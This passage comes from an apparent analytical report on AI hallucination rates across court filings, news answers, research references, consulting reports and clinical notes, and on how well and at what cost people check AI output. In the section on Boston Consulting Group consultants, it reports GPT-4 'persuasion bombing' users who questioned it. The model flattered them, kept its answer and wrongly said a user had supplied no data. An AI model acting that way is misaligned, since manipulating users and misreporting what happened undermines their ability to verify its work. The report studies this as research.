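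One early entry is the New York case Mata v. Avianca, from June 2023. Two lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Charlotin's entry lists ten fabricated items of case law, seven misrepresentations and one false quotation. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the two lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the rulings, which ChatGPT had also written.

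Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* gives a breakdown by the legal website LawDistrict of 3,609 errors in the database. Fabricated citations made up 53%, misrepresentations of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%.

Checking whether every citation exists would therefore expose only about half of the errors. But it would flag most of the filings for closer reading, because one filing often contains several kinds of error. Of the 50 newest entries that Charlotin listed on 30 May 2026, 42 involved at least one fabricated case, law or other item. The proportion among all filings with errors may be lower, since a court is more likely to notice a case that doesn't exist than a real one that a lawyer misdescribed.

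Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries on 12 October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and then to 361 in just over nine months of 2026. Only 117 of the lawyers' entries name the tool used. ChatGPT is the most common, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers.

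Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, analysed 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% came from solo practices or small firms. Small firms may check less or use cheaper tools, but they may also handle most of the cases in which these errors come to light. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many AI-assisted filings each kind of firm makes.

### From a count of cases to an error rate

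The same gap prevents anyone from turning the database into an error rate. The number of recorded cases is roughly

N × p × (1 − d) × g.

N is the number of filings that people write with AI, and p is the chance that such a filing contains a material error. As before, d is the chance that the person checking the filing catches the error. The last term, g, is the chance that the error comes to light, a court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision.

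Suppose people make 100,000 AI-assisted filings in a year, 2% contain a material error, filers catch 80% of those errors, and half of the rest reach the database. The database gains 200 cases. If the error rate falls to 1% the next year but people make 300,000 filings, and the other rates stay the same, the database gains 300 cases even though the error rate has halved. These figures are invented, but they show why a rising count is weak evidence that models are getting worse. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

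The count began to fall in 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which would mean a lower p. Lawyers may also have become more careful after three years of embarrassing headlines, which would raise d.

The fall may well be real, but it will probably shrink as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database listed about 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November 2026 total leaves 944 from earlier years, so he seems to have added about 230 older decisions during 2026. Only 86 more cases would bring the third quarter level with the first. However, he has already had several weeks to find late third-quarter cases,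 and he may find more from the first quarter too.

Other lists count cases by different rules. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales that year. The Bureau's list covers undisclosed AI use as well as invented law. In one case, a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement designed to secure the highest possible sentence. The judges condemned the practice, but their objection would apply even if the statement were accurate.

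The court cases give better evidence about L, the loss from an uncaught error. By Vaquill's count, when US courts ordered a payment in cases involving lawyers, the median sum was $3,000. If checking a brief's citations costs $200 and catches 80% of material errors, the break-even rate for a $3,000 loss is about 8%. But a court order is often the smaller part of the risk. Bot Mutiny describes a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister based an argument on an invented ruling. If such an error cost a client even 1% of that sum, the break-even rate for the same check would fall to about 0.12%.

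### Legal research tools

Developers of legal research tools try to prevent invented cases by having the model search a collection of legal documents before it answers. A 2025 Stanford study by Varun Magesh and colleagues tested these tools and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of their answers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. At the 17% rate, a $20 check of each answer that catches 80% of these errors pays for itself if an uncaught error would cost more than about $150, as it would in nearly all legal work.

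Those rates are out of date, since the article is older than every model on the December 2026 LAB-AA list, but lawyers still get into trouble with such tools. In April 2026, a US appeals court dealt with a lawyer who admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product sold with the Westlaw legal database. Vaquill quotes the court's warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

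Benchmark results are mixed on how much legal work has improved since the Stanford study. On HalluHard's legal questions, two 2025 models with web search hallucinated in 33% and 36% of the claims checked. Those rates are close to the top of the Stanford range, but HalluHard uses deliberately difficult questions and counts claims rather than whole answers. The best model on LAB-AA made about one material hallucination in every 33 documents, but that test excludes citations to case law and statutes, which make up most of the errors in Charlotin's database. Based on the LAB-AA result, a law firm could reasonably reduce its checks on summaries of a client's own documents, but not on legal citations.

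### Answers about the news

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organised an audit of answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages for the EBU's report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems. The last two figures add up to 51%, so at least 6% of answers had both faults.

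The 45% figure is too high to use as a hallucination rate. An answer without a source may still be correct, although the reader will need longer to check it. The 20% figure is closer, but it includes outdated information as well as invented details.

Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than twice the share for any other assistant, and EBU (2025) attributes this largely to poor sourcing. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The overall figure therefore overstates how often those three had significant issues.

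The EBU reports some improvement since a smaller BBC study earlier in 2025, but warns that its results, which come from many broadcasters, are not directly comparable with the BBC's. All four companies have changed their models since the EBU study, so it is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes to look for than of today's error rate.

Models could do well on short questions and still produce the EBU's results. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search got about 95% of SimpleQA's questions right, while a fifth of the news answers had major accuracy problems. Each SimpleQA question has one settled answer, but an answer about the news usually makes several statements about events that may have changed that week. If an answer contains ten statements and each has a 2.2% chance of a major error, about 20% of answers will contain at least one such error, assuming the errors are independent.

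A reader who gets a minor story wrong may lose very little, so checking every answer would rarely be worth the time, but a journalist who publishes the same answer risks much more. Two writers who knew AI well still published faulty quotations. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that Benj Edwards, a reporter who covered AI, lost his job after publishing quotations that a model had made up. The *New York Times* also found invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and truth.

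### References in research papers

Scientific papers offer the best field evidence, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They looked up each title in two large databases, removed non-academic sources, and searched Google Scholar for the titles still missing.

Some real references always fail such a search because of misspellings or obscure journals. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share of references that had no match before chatbots became common, and counted only the increase above that level as invented. They didn't try to decide which individual references these were. The table gives their estimates for August 2025.

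| Collection | Main content | Hallucinated share of references |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in mathematics, physics and computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed journal articles | 0.27% |

Zhao and colleagues extrapolate to 146,932 hallucinated references in these collections for all of 2025. This method could also count an increase in unmatched references that AI didn't cause. But the share rose most in fields where the wording of abstracts suggests heavy use of language models, which makes AI the most likely cause. The estimate also leaves out real titles listed with the wrong authors or journal, and real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for. Zhao and colleagues consider the second error more common than invented titles and harder to detect.

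Experiments on models give far higher rates. Zhao and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they supplied. Both sets of figures can be right because people still find most references themselves and remove some of the fabricated ones. If models supplied 2% of all references, 20% of those were fabricated, and authors caught none, about 0.4% of references in the literature would be fabricated, close to arXiv's rate. The result would be the same if models supplied 10% of references, with the same share fabricated, and authors caught four out of five fabrications. We can't tell from the audit which case is closer to the truth, so it is little help in judging how carefully authors check references.

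The risk of citation errors also depends on how people use the models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten commercial models. When the prompt didn't ask for references, none of 3,030 replies contained a formal citation. A researcher who uses a model only to improve a paper's wording may therefore run little risk, but the risk is large for one who asks it to fill in a reference list.

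The errors are also thinly spread. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase came from papers with a small share of fabricated references. Spot checks are therefore likely to miss them. If one reference in a list of 40 is invented, an editor who looks up ten of them has a one-in-four chance of finding it.

Journals caught few of these errors. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Editing, peer review and authors' own corrections together removed about 15% of them. Few reviewers look up every reference, so a check designed to find hallucinated ones could catch many more.

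### Conference papers and different ways of counting

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from six language-technology conferences held in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 2,950 papers with references it couldn't match. The researchers checked those references by hand and confirmed at least one hallucinated reference in 295 papers. The share of papers affected rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at the last of the six conferences.

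Sakai and colleagues call their result a lower bound because they looked only for certain types of reference and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. They also warn that an author may have copied a false reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a language model.

In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE TS conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The 17 came from only seven publications, so a few authors could account for much of the rise.

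Two audits that covered NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave very different results for 2025. *HALLMARK* (2026) describes an audit of 4,841 accepted papers by GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text. The audit found fabricated citations in 53 papers, about 1%. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Russinovich and colleagues, who examined papers from NeurIPS and a computer security conference. Roughly one paper in twenty had at least two references that were probably fabricated.

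The second study counted a paper only if it had two suspect references, yet it still found a share about five times as large. The inclusion of security papers may explain part of the gap, but the two teams probably also differed in how they distinguished fabricated references from badly garbled ones. Comparisons between years or fields are therefore more reliable when the figures come from the same audit.

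### Consulting reports

In the best-known consulting case, Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a report. Willison (2025) quotes a news article saying that the firm agreed to a partial refund after admitting it had used generative AI. According to the newsletter dustincoledata, Deloitte's report cited nonexistent academic papers, attributed invented quotations to a real judge, and named a second judge who didn't exist.

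The newsletter describes two more cases from 2026. EY withdrew a report in which 16 of the 27 citations were invented, credited to the wrong source or impossible to follow. KPMG withdrew a report on AI after an outside analysis found that only 5 of its 45 citations checked out. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) also covers the KPMG case.

More than half of the citations in the EY report were bad, but a client can't use the error rates within these reports to estimate the chance that the next report will contain an invented source. People publicise these reports because they are bad, and nobody has counted how many other reports from the same firms are sound.

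A firm can still use these cases to decide whether to check its own citations. Suppose looking up a report's 45 citations costs $400, the check catches 90% of fabricated ones, and a public withdrawal would cost the firm $100,000 in refunds and lost business. The check is worth doing if more than 0.44% of reports, about one in 225, would otherwise lead to a withdrawal. A large firm that publishes hundreds of reports a year could lose money by skipping the check even if withdrawals were rare.

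### Clinical notes

Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. In May 2026, Ontario's auditor general reported on tests the province had run on these programs before approving any for doctors. According to a Canadian news item reposted on home.social's *#aierrors*, evaluators found serious errors in transcripts from 20 programs, including incorrect or missing information and hallucinations. The finding shows that the problem wasn't confined to one supplier, but it doesn't establish how often doctors would encounter such errors.

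In the pilot study of machine-drafted notes described earlier, 5.3% of cases had an error that might cause serious or imminent harm. Omissions outnumbered hallucinations both in that study and in the physicians' comments on chart summaries, so a test for false statements alone would miss many of the errors.

A doctor checking a note about a patient they have just seen may remember a symptom that the note leaves out. But a doctor checking a summary of someone else's records must go back to the records to find omissions. Checking a summary properly could therefore take much longer than checking a note, even if both contained the same number of errors.

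The error rate in the pilot study makes a strong case for checking consultation notes. Suppose reading a draft takes $5 worth of a doctor's time and catches half of the dangerous errors. If 5.3% of notes contain such an error, as in the pilot, reading every draft is worthwhile when an error would cause a loss of more than about $190. A missed allergy or a wrong dose could easily cost more. If a newer scribe reduced the rate to 0.1%, the threshold would rise to $10,000, and reading every draft would still be worthwhile for errors that could put a patient in hospital.

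### Newer models and older habits

By late 2026, the newest models had almost stopped making up references, according to an analysis reported in *Nature* and summarised in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. Researchers tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 for 50 traits that earlier papers had found in language models, using the original prompts. Nearly half of the traits had mostly disappeared in the newer models. The analysis has not been peer reviewed, and the old prompts are an easy test for any model trained on them.

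The result fits with the decline in court cases during 2026 and with HalluHard, in which web search removed most of Claude Opus 4.5's faulty references. But the result doesn't extend to invented package names. In Churilov's test of these, the best model of early 2026 did no better than the best of 2024.

Research papers seem to show the opposite trend, with fabricated references still increasing in late 2025. This is partly because most of the papers in these audits came out before the newest models did, and their authors may have written them months earlier. Another reason, according to Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University quoted by UA.News, is that more people now use language models for their papers, and some use older models.

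A few people using an old model can greatly increase an organisation's error rate. Suppose the newest model invents 0.1% of the references it supplies and an older free one invents 20%. If staff get 90% of their references from the new model and 10% from the old one, about 2.1% of the references will be invented, more than 95% of them by the old model. A manager who assumed everyone used the new model would expect one invented reference in a thousand instead of about 21.

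## How well people catch errors, and what checking costs

Most of the calculations so far assume that a checker catches 80% of material errors. Researchers have tested this by planting errors in AI output and asking professionals to review it. In some of these experiments, the professionals missed most of the errors.

### Wrong drafts that doctors sent

In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors saw 18 patients' messages with draft replies and could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits, and that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct the errors adequately. If that range covers the four errors,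 only 5 to 7 of the 20 doctors caught each one, so d, the chance that the checker catches an error, is between 25% and 35%. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error.

If the checker catches 30% of errors (d = 30%), the $20 check on the $5,000 task breaks even at an error rate of 1.3%, up from the earlier figure of 0.5%. The doctors noticed little wrong with the drafts, which 75% of them considered safe.

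People are much better at catching some kinds of error. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes its sentence nonsensical, so it is probably easier to spot than a plausible statement invented by a language model.

Evidence on other professions is scarcer and mostly older. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) collects studies in which some programmers skimmed AI code instead of reading it closely, and law exams written with AI were more likely to miss hidden issues. These studies show that people outside medicine also check carelessly, but they don't give a value of d for lawyers or programmers. The closest figure comes from the audit of research papers described earlier, which found that authors, editors and reviewers together removed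 only about 15% of hallucinated references between preprint and publication.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, both known from older systems in fields such as aviation. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. A doctor reading a chart summary might never learn of a transplant assessment that the summary omits, or might treat a severe valve disease as moderate because of an error in the summary.

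The usual explanation for missed errors is limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automated systems in aviation, medicine and the military. They concluded that how people divide their attention explains both why they rely on a system and why they fail to verify its advice. If they are right, a busy reviewer may accept bad drafts without being lazy or unusually trusting. Language models also give fluent explanations, which make their advice seem more credible.

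Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but even very experienced radiologists are often misled. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions labelled as AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When it was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These percentages may not carry over to text, since mammograms are images.

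The same paper describes a study by Gaube and colleagues, who gave people advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made people less accurate whichever label it carried. An office should therefore expect some staff to accept bad drafts from colleagues as well as from models.

### Warnings, explanations and time pressure

Warnings can help if they point to particular outputs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had AI training. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the trial tested a warning that combined ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks with a rating for each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. Three language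 models from different families supplied the ratings.

The doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small. The score covers reasoning on all six cases, so it doesn't show how many of the planted errors the doctors caught. We also can't tell which part of the warning worked. The traffic light seems more promising because doctors can use it to decide where to look, while a general accuracy figure applies equally to every case.

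Explanations have a poorer record of helping people catch errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews trials of doctors working with AI, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. An explanation gives readers more to check, and those who don't check it may only become more confident in the answer.

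In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated a quantity from a tissue sample and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of all assessments. The rate of these harmful changes was the same with and without time pressure, but under pressure the pathologists who followed wrong advice ended up further from the correct value.

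That 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right, so it doesn't mean the pathologists caught 93% of the AI's errors.

### Consultants who argued with the model

A study of staff at the Boston Consulting Group suggests that asking a model about its answer, a natural way to check it, can leave the user worse informed. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier GPT-4 experiment on the firm's consultants, with more than 750 participants, and warns that using the model for the wrong tasks could destroy significant value.

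In the later study, the researchers asked consultants to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Of the 244 consultants (Stackpole, 2026, *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*), 72 tried to validate GPT-4's output (Walsh, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*). The researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts and sorted the model's replies by the kind of persuasion in them.

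When the consultants asked for justification, GPT-4 usually answered with more statistics and analysis supporting its original conclusion. If they pressed further, its replies became apologetic and flattering but kept the same recommendation. Still more questions led to a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. In one example, the model apologised "for the confusion" and then said the user had failed to provide any financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

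Walsh doesn't report how many consultants gave in, so the study yields no value of d. It also used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and newer models may respond differently when challenged. But with any model, a reply from the system that made an error is not independent evidence about that error, just as comparing two answers from one model misses any mistake it makes twice. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat. A consultant can check a sales figure against the company's accounts in a minute or two.

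### When errors become rare

As models improve, checkers see fewer errors, which may make them worse at finding those that remain. Psychologists have found a similar effect in visual search, where people look for a target in an image, as baggage screeners look for weapons. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and become less willing to decide that a doubtful item is a target.

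No one appears to have tested this effect on AI text by varying only how rare the errors are. It could be smaller than in image searches, because a checker who has to compare every figure in a summary with the source can't so easily stop early. But a fluent paragraph shows no sign that it contains errors, which could make the effect larger.

The existing experiments can't settle it either, because in most of them researchers plant errors far more often than a good product would make them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports one exception, a trial in which pathologists reviewed lung samples with an AI model's help. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those 120 a pathologist adopted the error and lost accuracy as a result.

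| Reviewers | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20 doctors, replies to patients | 22% | 13 to 15 of them failed to correct the errors |
| 27 radiologists, mammograms | 30% | 20% to 46% of ratings correct when the AI was wrong |
| 72 doctors, written cases | 50% | Warnings raised scores by 7.6 points |
| Pathologists, lung samples | 2.3% | Harmful adoption in 12 of 120 wrong predictions |

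Errors were rarest in the lung trial, and the pathologists seem to have resisted most of them. But the count of 12 excludes anyone who would have got the case wrong even without AI, so the pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108. The tasks also differ too much for a comparison between rows to show whether the rarity of errors affects how well people catch them.

This example uses invented error and catch rates to illustrate what the effect would mean if it applied to text. It compares 1,000 outputs from an older model with 1,000 from a newer one, and every output gets a $20 check.

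| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 50 | 5 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 60% |
| Errors caught | 45 | 3 |
| Errors remaining | 5 | 2 |
| Outputs checked for each error caught | 22 | 333 |
| Cost of each error caught | $444 | $6,667 |

After checking, the newer model's output has two errors left, compared with five in the older model's. But catching each error in the newer model's output takes 15 times as much checking. If an uncaught error costs $5,000, checking the older model's work saves far more than it costs, while checking the newer model's loses money.

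The 1,000 checks cost $20,000, so they break even at four errors caught, but the checkers find only three in the newer model's work. If the checkers had still caught 90% of the newer model's errors, they would have found 4.5 on average, at $4,444 each, and full checking would still have been worthwhile. The drop in d makes full checking cost more than it saves, so an office might benefit from keeping its checkers alert.

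Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into the scanner's display. An office could plant 45 known errors among the 1,000 outputs, which would bring the total back to 50, and then, before the documents went out, remove any that the checkers missed. The office would also learn its d, which few offices know. However, someone might forget to remove a planted error.

### How often professionals err without AI

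A model with a 2% error rate may be more accurate than the person who used to do the job. The break-even rule applies to people's work too. If an office doesn't check a junior employee's summaries when 2% of them contain a material error, it has no reason to check summaries from a model with the same error rate, provided that a check costs as much, catches as many errors and prevents the same loss.

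Few studies measure professionals with and without AI on the same cases. One dataset of chest X-rays allows this comparison, and Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyzed one clinician's results from it in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. They counted a reading as correct only if it matched expert radiologists on all 14 possible findings.

| | Cases right, out of 38 | Share right |
|---|---|---|
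| Clinician alone | 17 | 44.7% |
| AI alone | 14 | 36.8% |
| Clinician with AI | 15 | 39.5% |

By this standard, the clinician was wrong in 55% of cases without AI. The standard is strict, because one wrong finding out of 14 makes the whole reading wrong. If mistakes on different findings were independent, the clinician would have erred on about 5.6% of individual findings and the AI on about 6.9%, a difference that is small compared with either error rate.

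With AI, the clinician took about a third less time but got two fewer cases right than when working alone. Huang and colleagues calculate from these figures that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate depends on a difference of one case, 15 against 14, so one lucky or unlucky reading would change it a lot.

Language models have sometimes done better than doctors on written cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 doctors. Half could use GPT-4, and the rest used conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. The doctors with access to GPT-4 must have ignored much of its good advice or not made full use of it.

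*AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view. But the doctors working with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. When the model is more reliable than the reviewer, the break-even formula can overstate the value of a check because it omits false alarms.

These trials used cases that someone had already written up. In a clinic, a doctor has to notice the symptom and ask the right question before there is a case to give to a model, so a high score on written cases doesn't show that the model could replace the doctor who reviews its answers. The score does suggest that some checks should be given to a specialist or skipped, rather than left to whoever is available.

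### The time that checking takes

The main burden of checking is the time it takes, which researchers have measured less often than accuracy. *For the record* describes a simulation in which clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. This would save time only if the doctor used to take longer than that to write the notes.

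In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 took a median of 519 seconds per case and doctors without it took 565, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *AI Consilium* also covers a later trial by the same group, in which doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on treatment decisions but took longer.

Results are similar for AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of these drafts. In real clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and edited nearly all those they used. Many felt that the drafts reduced their burden, but measurements didn't consistently show that they saved time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The AI drafts often missed the clinical context and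 needed editing, and Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that they could sometimes add to the doctor's work.

Some of the time spent checking goes to drafts that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. If a doctor spends ten seconds reading each of five drafts and uses one, the doctor has spent 50 seconds to get one useful draft, before any editing.

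Surveys are a weaker guide to cost, because people report what they believe they do. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom said they check AI output, for example by comparing it with other sources online. Three of the five researchers work for Google, which sells AI products and benefits if the public seems careful, and the other two work for the Ad Council Research Institute. People who say they check may also do it badly, as happened with the doctors who considered their drafts safe.

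### Code review after output doubled

Software companies keep records of who reviewed what, so researchers can see how checking changes when AI multiplies the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the product. The company supplied the data, but none of its employees took part in the analysis or the writing.

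The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was making 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 in early 2025. AI probably did not cause all of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and attributed an increase of about 1.46 times to AI. They warn that the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

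The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The next table shows the effect on review by comparing every 100 pull requests from early 2025 with the 310 that took their place. The shares come from He and colleagues, and the counts are calculated from those shares.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
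| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 (89%) | 211 (68%) |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 (39%) | 65 (21%) |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 (11%) | 99 (32%) |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 (19%) | 260 (84%) |

People reviewed and commented on more code than before, but the amount of code that no colleague looked at rose ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. Those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or not read it at all, and the records don't show which.

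The available indicators of quality barely changed. Developers merged 91% of pull requests before and 85% at the end, which He and colleagues regard as essentially unchanged. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the week or two after merging code written with AI, developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature.

The missing human reviews may have been partly a waste of time, since a review that rarely finds a serious fault has a low p × d. But AI reviewers took over much of the work in the same months, and they may have caught faults that people no longer looked for. The measures also miss security holes, faults that surface a year later, and code that nobody understands well enough to repair. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

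Open-source projects show a milder version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that rate stayed steady from early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI.

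That gap disappears when each contributor, rather than each pull request, gets equal weight, so a few prolific contributors seem to account for it. The review rate among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents spread, so they already worked with less review than others.

### When skipping the check pays the worker

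Huang and colleagues suggest that a worker with sound judgement may still choose not to check for errors, because the employer bears most of the loss. This explanation differs from automation bias, which attributes a missed error to a lapse.

In the model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or use the AI's result unchecked. The worker chooses the option with the largest personal benefit after subtracting the effort. Putting more effort into a check catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand.

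A worked case shows how a small change can flip the worker's choice. In the paper's default settings, a success is worth 8 points to the worker and a failure costs 6. For the employer, the figures are 14 and 12, and the employer bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand. Suppose doing so costs this worker 1.25 points of effort, and that even a full-effort check would catch only 17% of the AI's errors. Doing the task by hand is then worth

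8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 1.25 = 3.25 points.

If the AI is right 65% of the time, using it without checking is worth 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35, or 3.10 points, so the worker keeps working by hand. If the AI's accuracy improves to 67%, the value rises to 3.38, and the worker hands over every task without checking the AI's work. The last row of the table shows a colleague whose full-effort check would catch 80% of errors.

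| Worker | AI's success rate | Best choice for the worker | Tasks done correctly | Worker's benefit | Employer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checker | 65% | Work by hand | 75% | 3.25 | 7.13 |
| Weak checker | 67% | Use AI, don't check | 67% | 3.38 | 5.42 |
| Strong checker | 67% | Use AI and check | 85% | 4.94 | 9.74 |

A slightly better AI makes the weak checker's output worse and reduces the employer's benefit by almost a quarter, but it raises that benefit by more than a third when the checker is strong.

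In this model, the switch between working by hand and handing the work to AI is sudden. Once a worker uses AI, the amount of checking rises gradually with their skill at finding errors, so someone whose skill is just high enough to make checking worthwhile will check only a little. Huang and colleagues also find cases in which a modest gain in checking skill leads a worker to start using AI before the skill is good enough to protect the employer.

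The flip is sharper in the model than it would be in an office because the model assumes that the worker knows exactly how reliable the AI is and that all tasks are equally hard. Real workers would switch first on the tasks they trust the AI with most. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the share of work delegated, some workers delegate only part of it and the change is more gradual. If workers overestimate the AI, more of them delegate work they would have done better themselves. The model also assumes that checking never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The pathologists' 38 harmful switches suggest this is too optimistic, although in their case the bad advice came from the machine.

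The X-ray data don't test the theory, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They show only how someone could estimate its quantities from real records.

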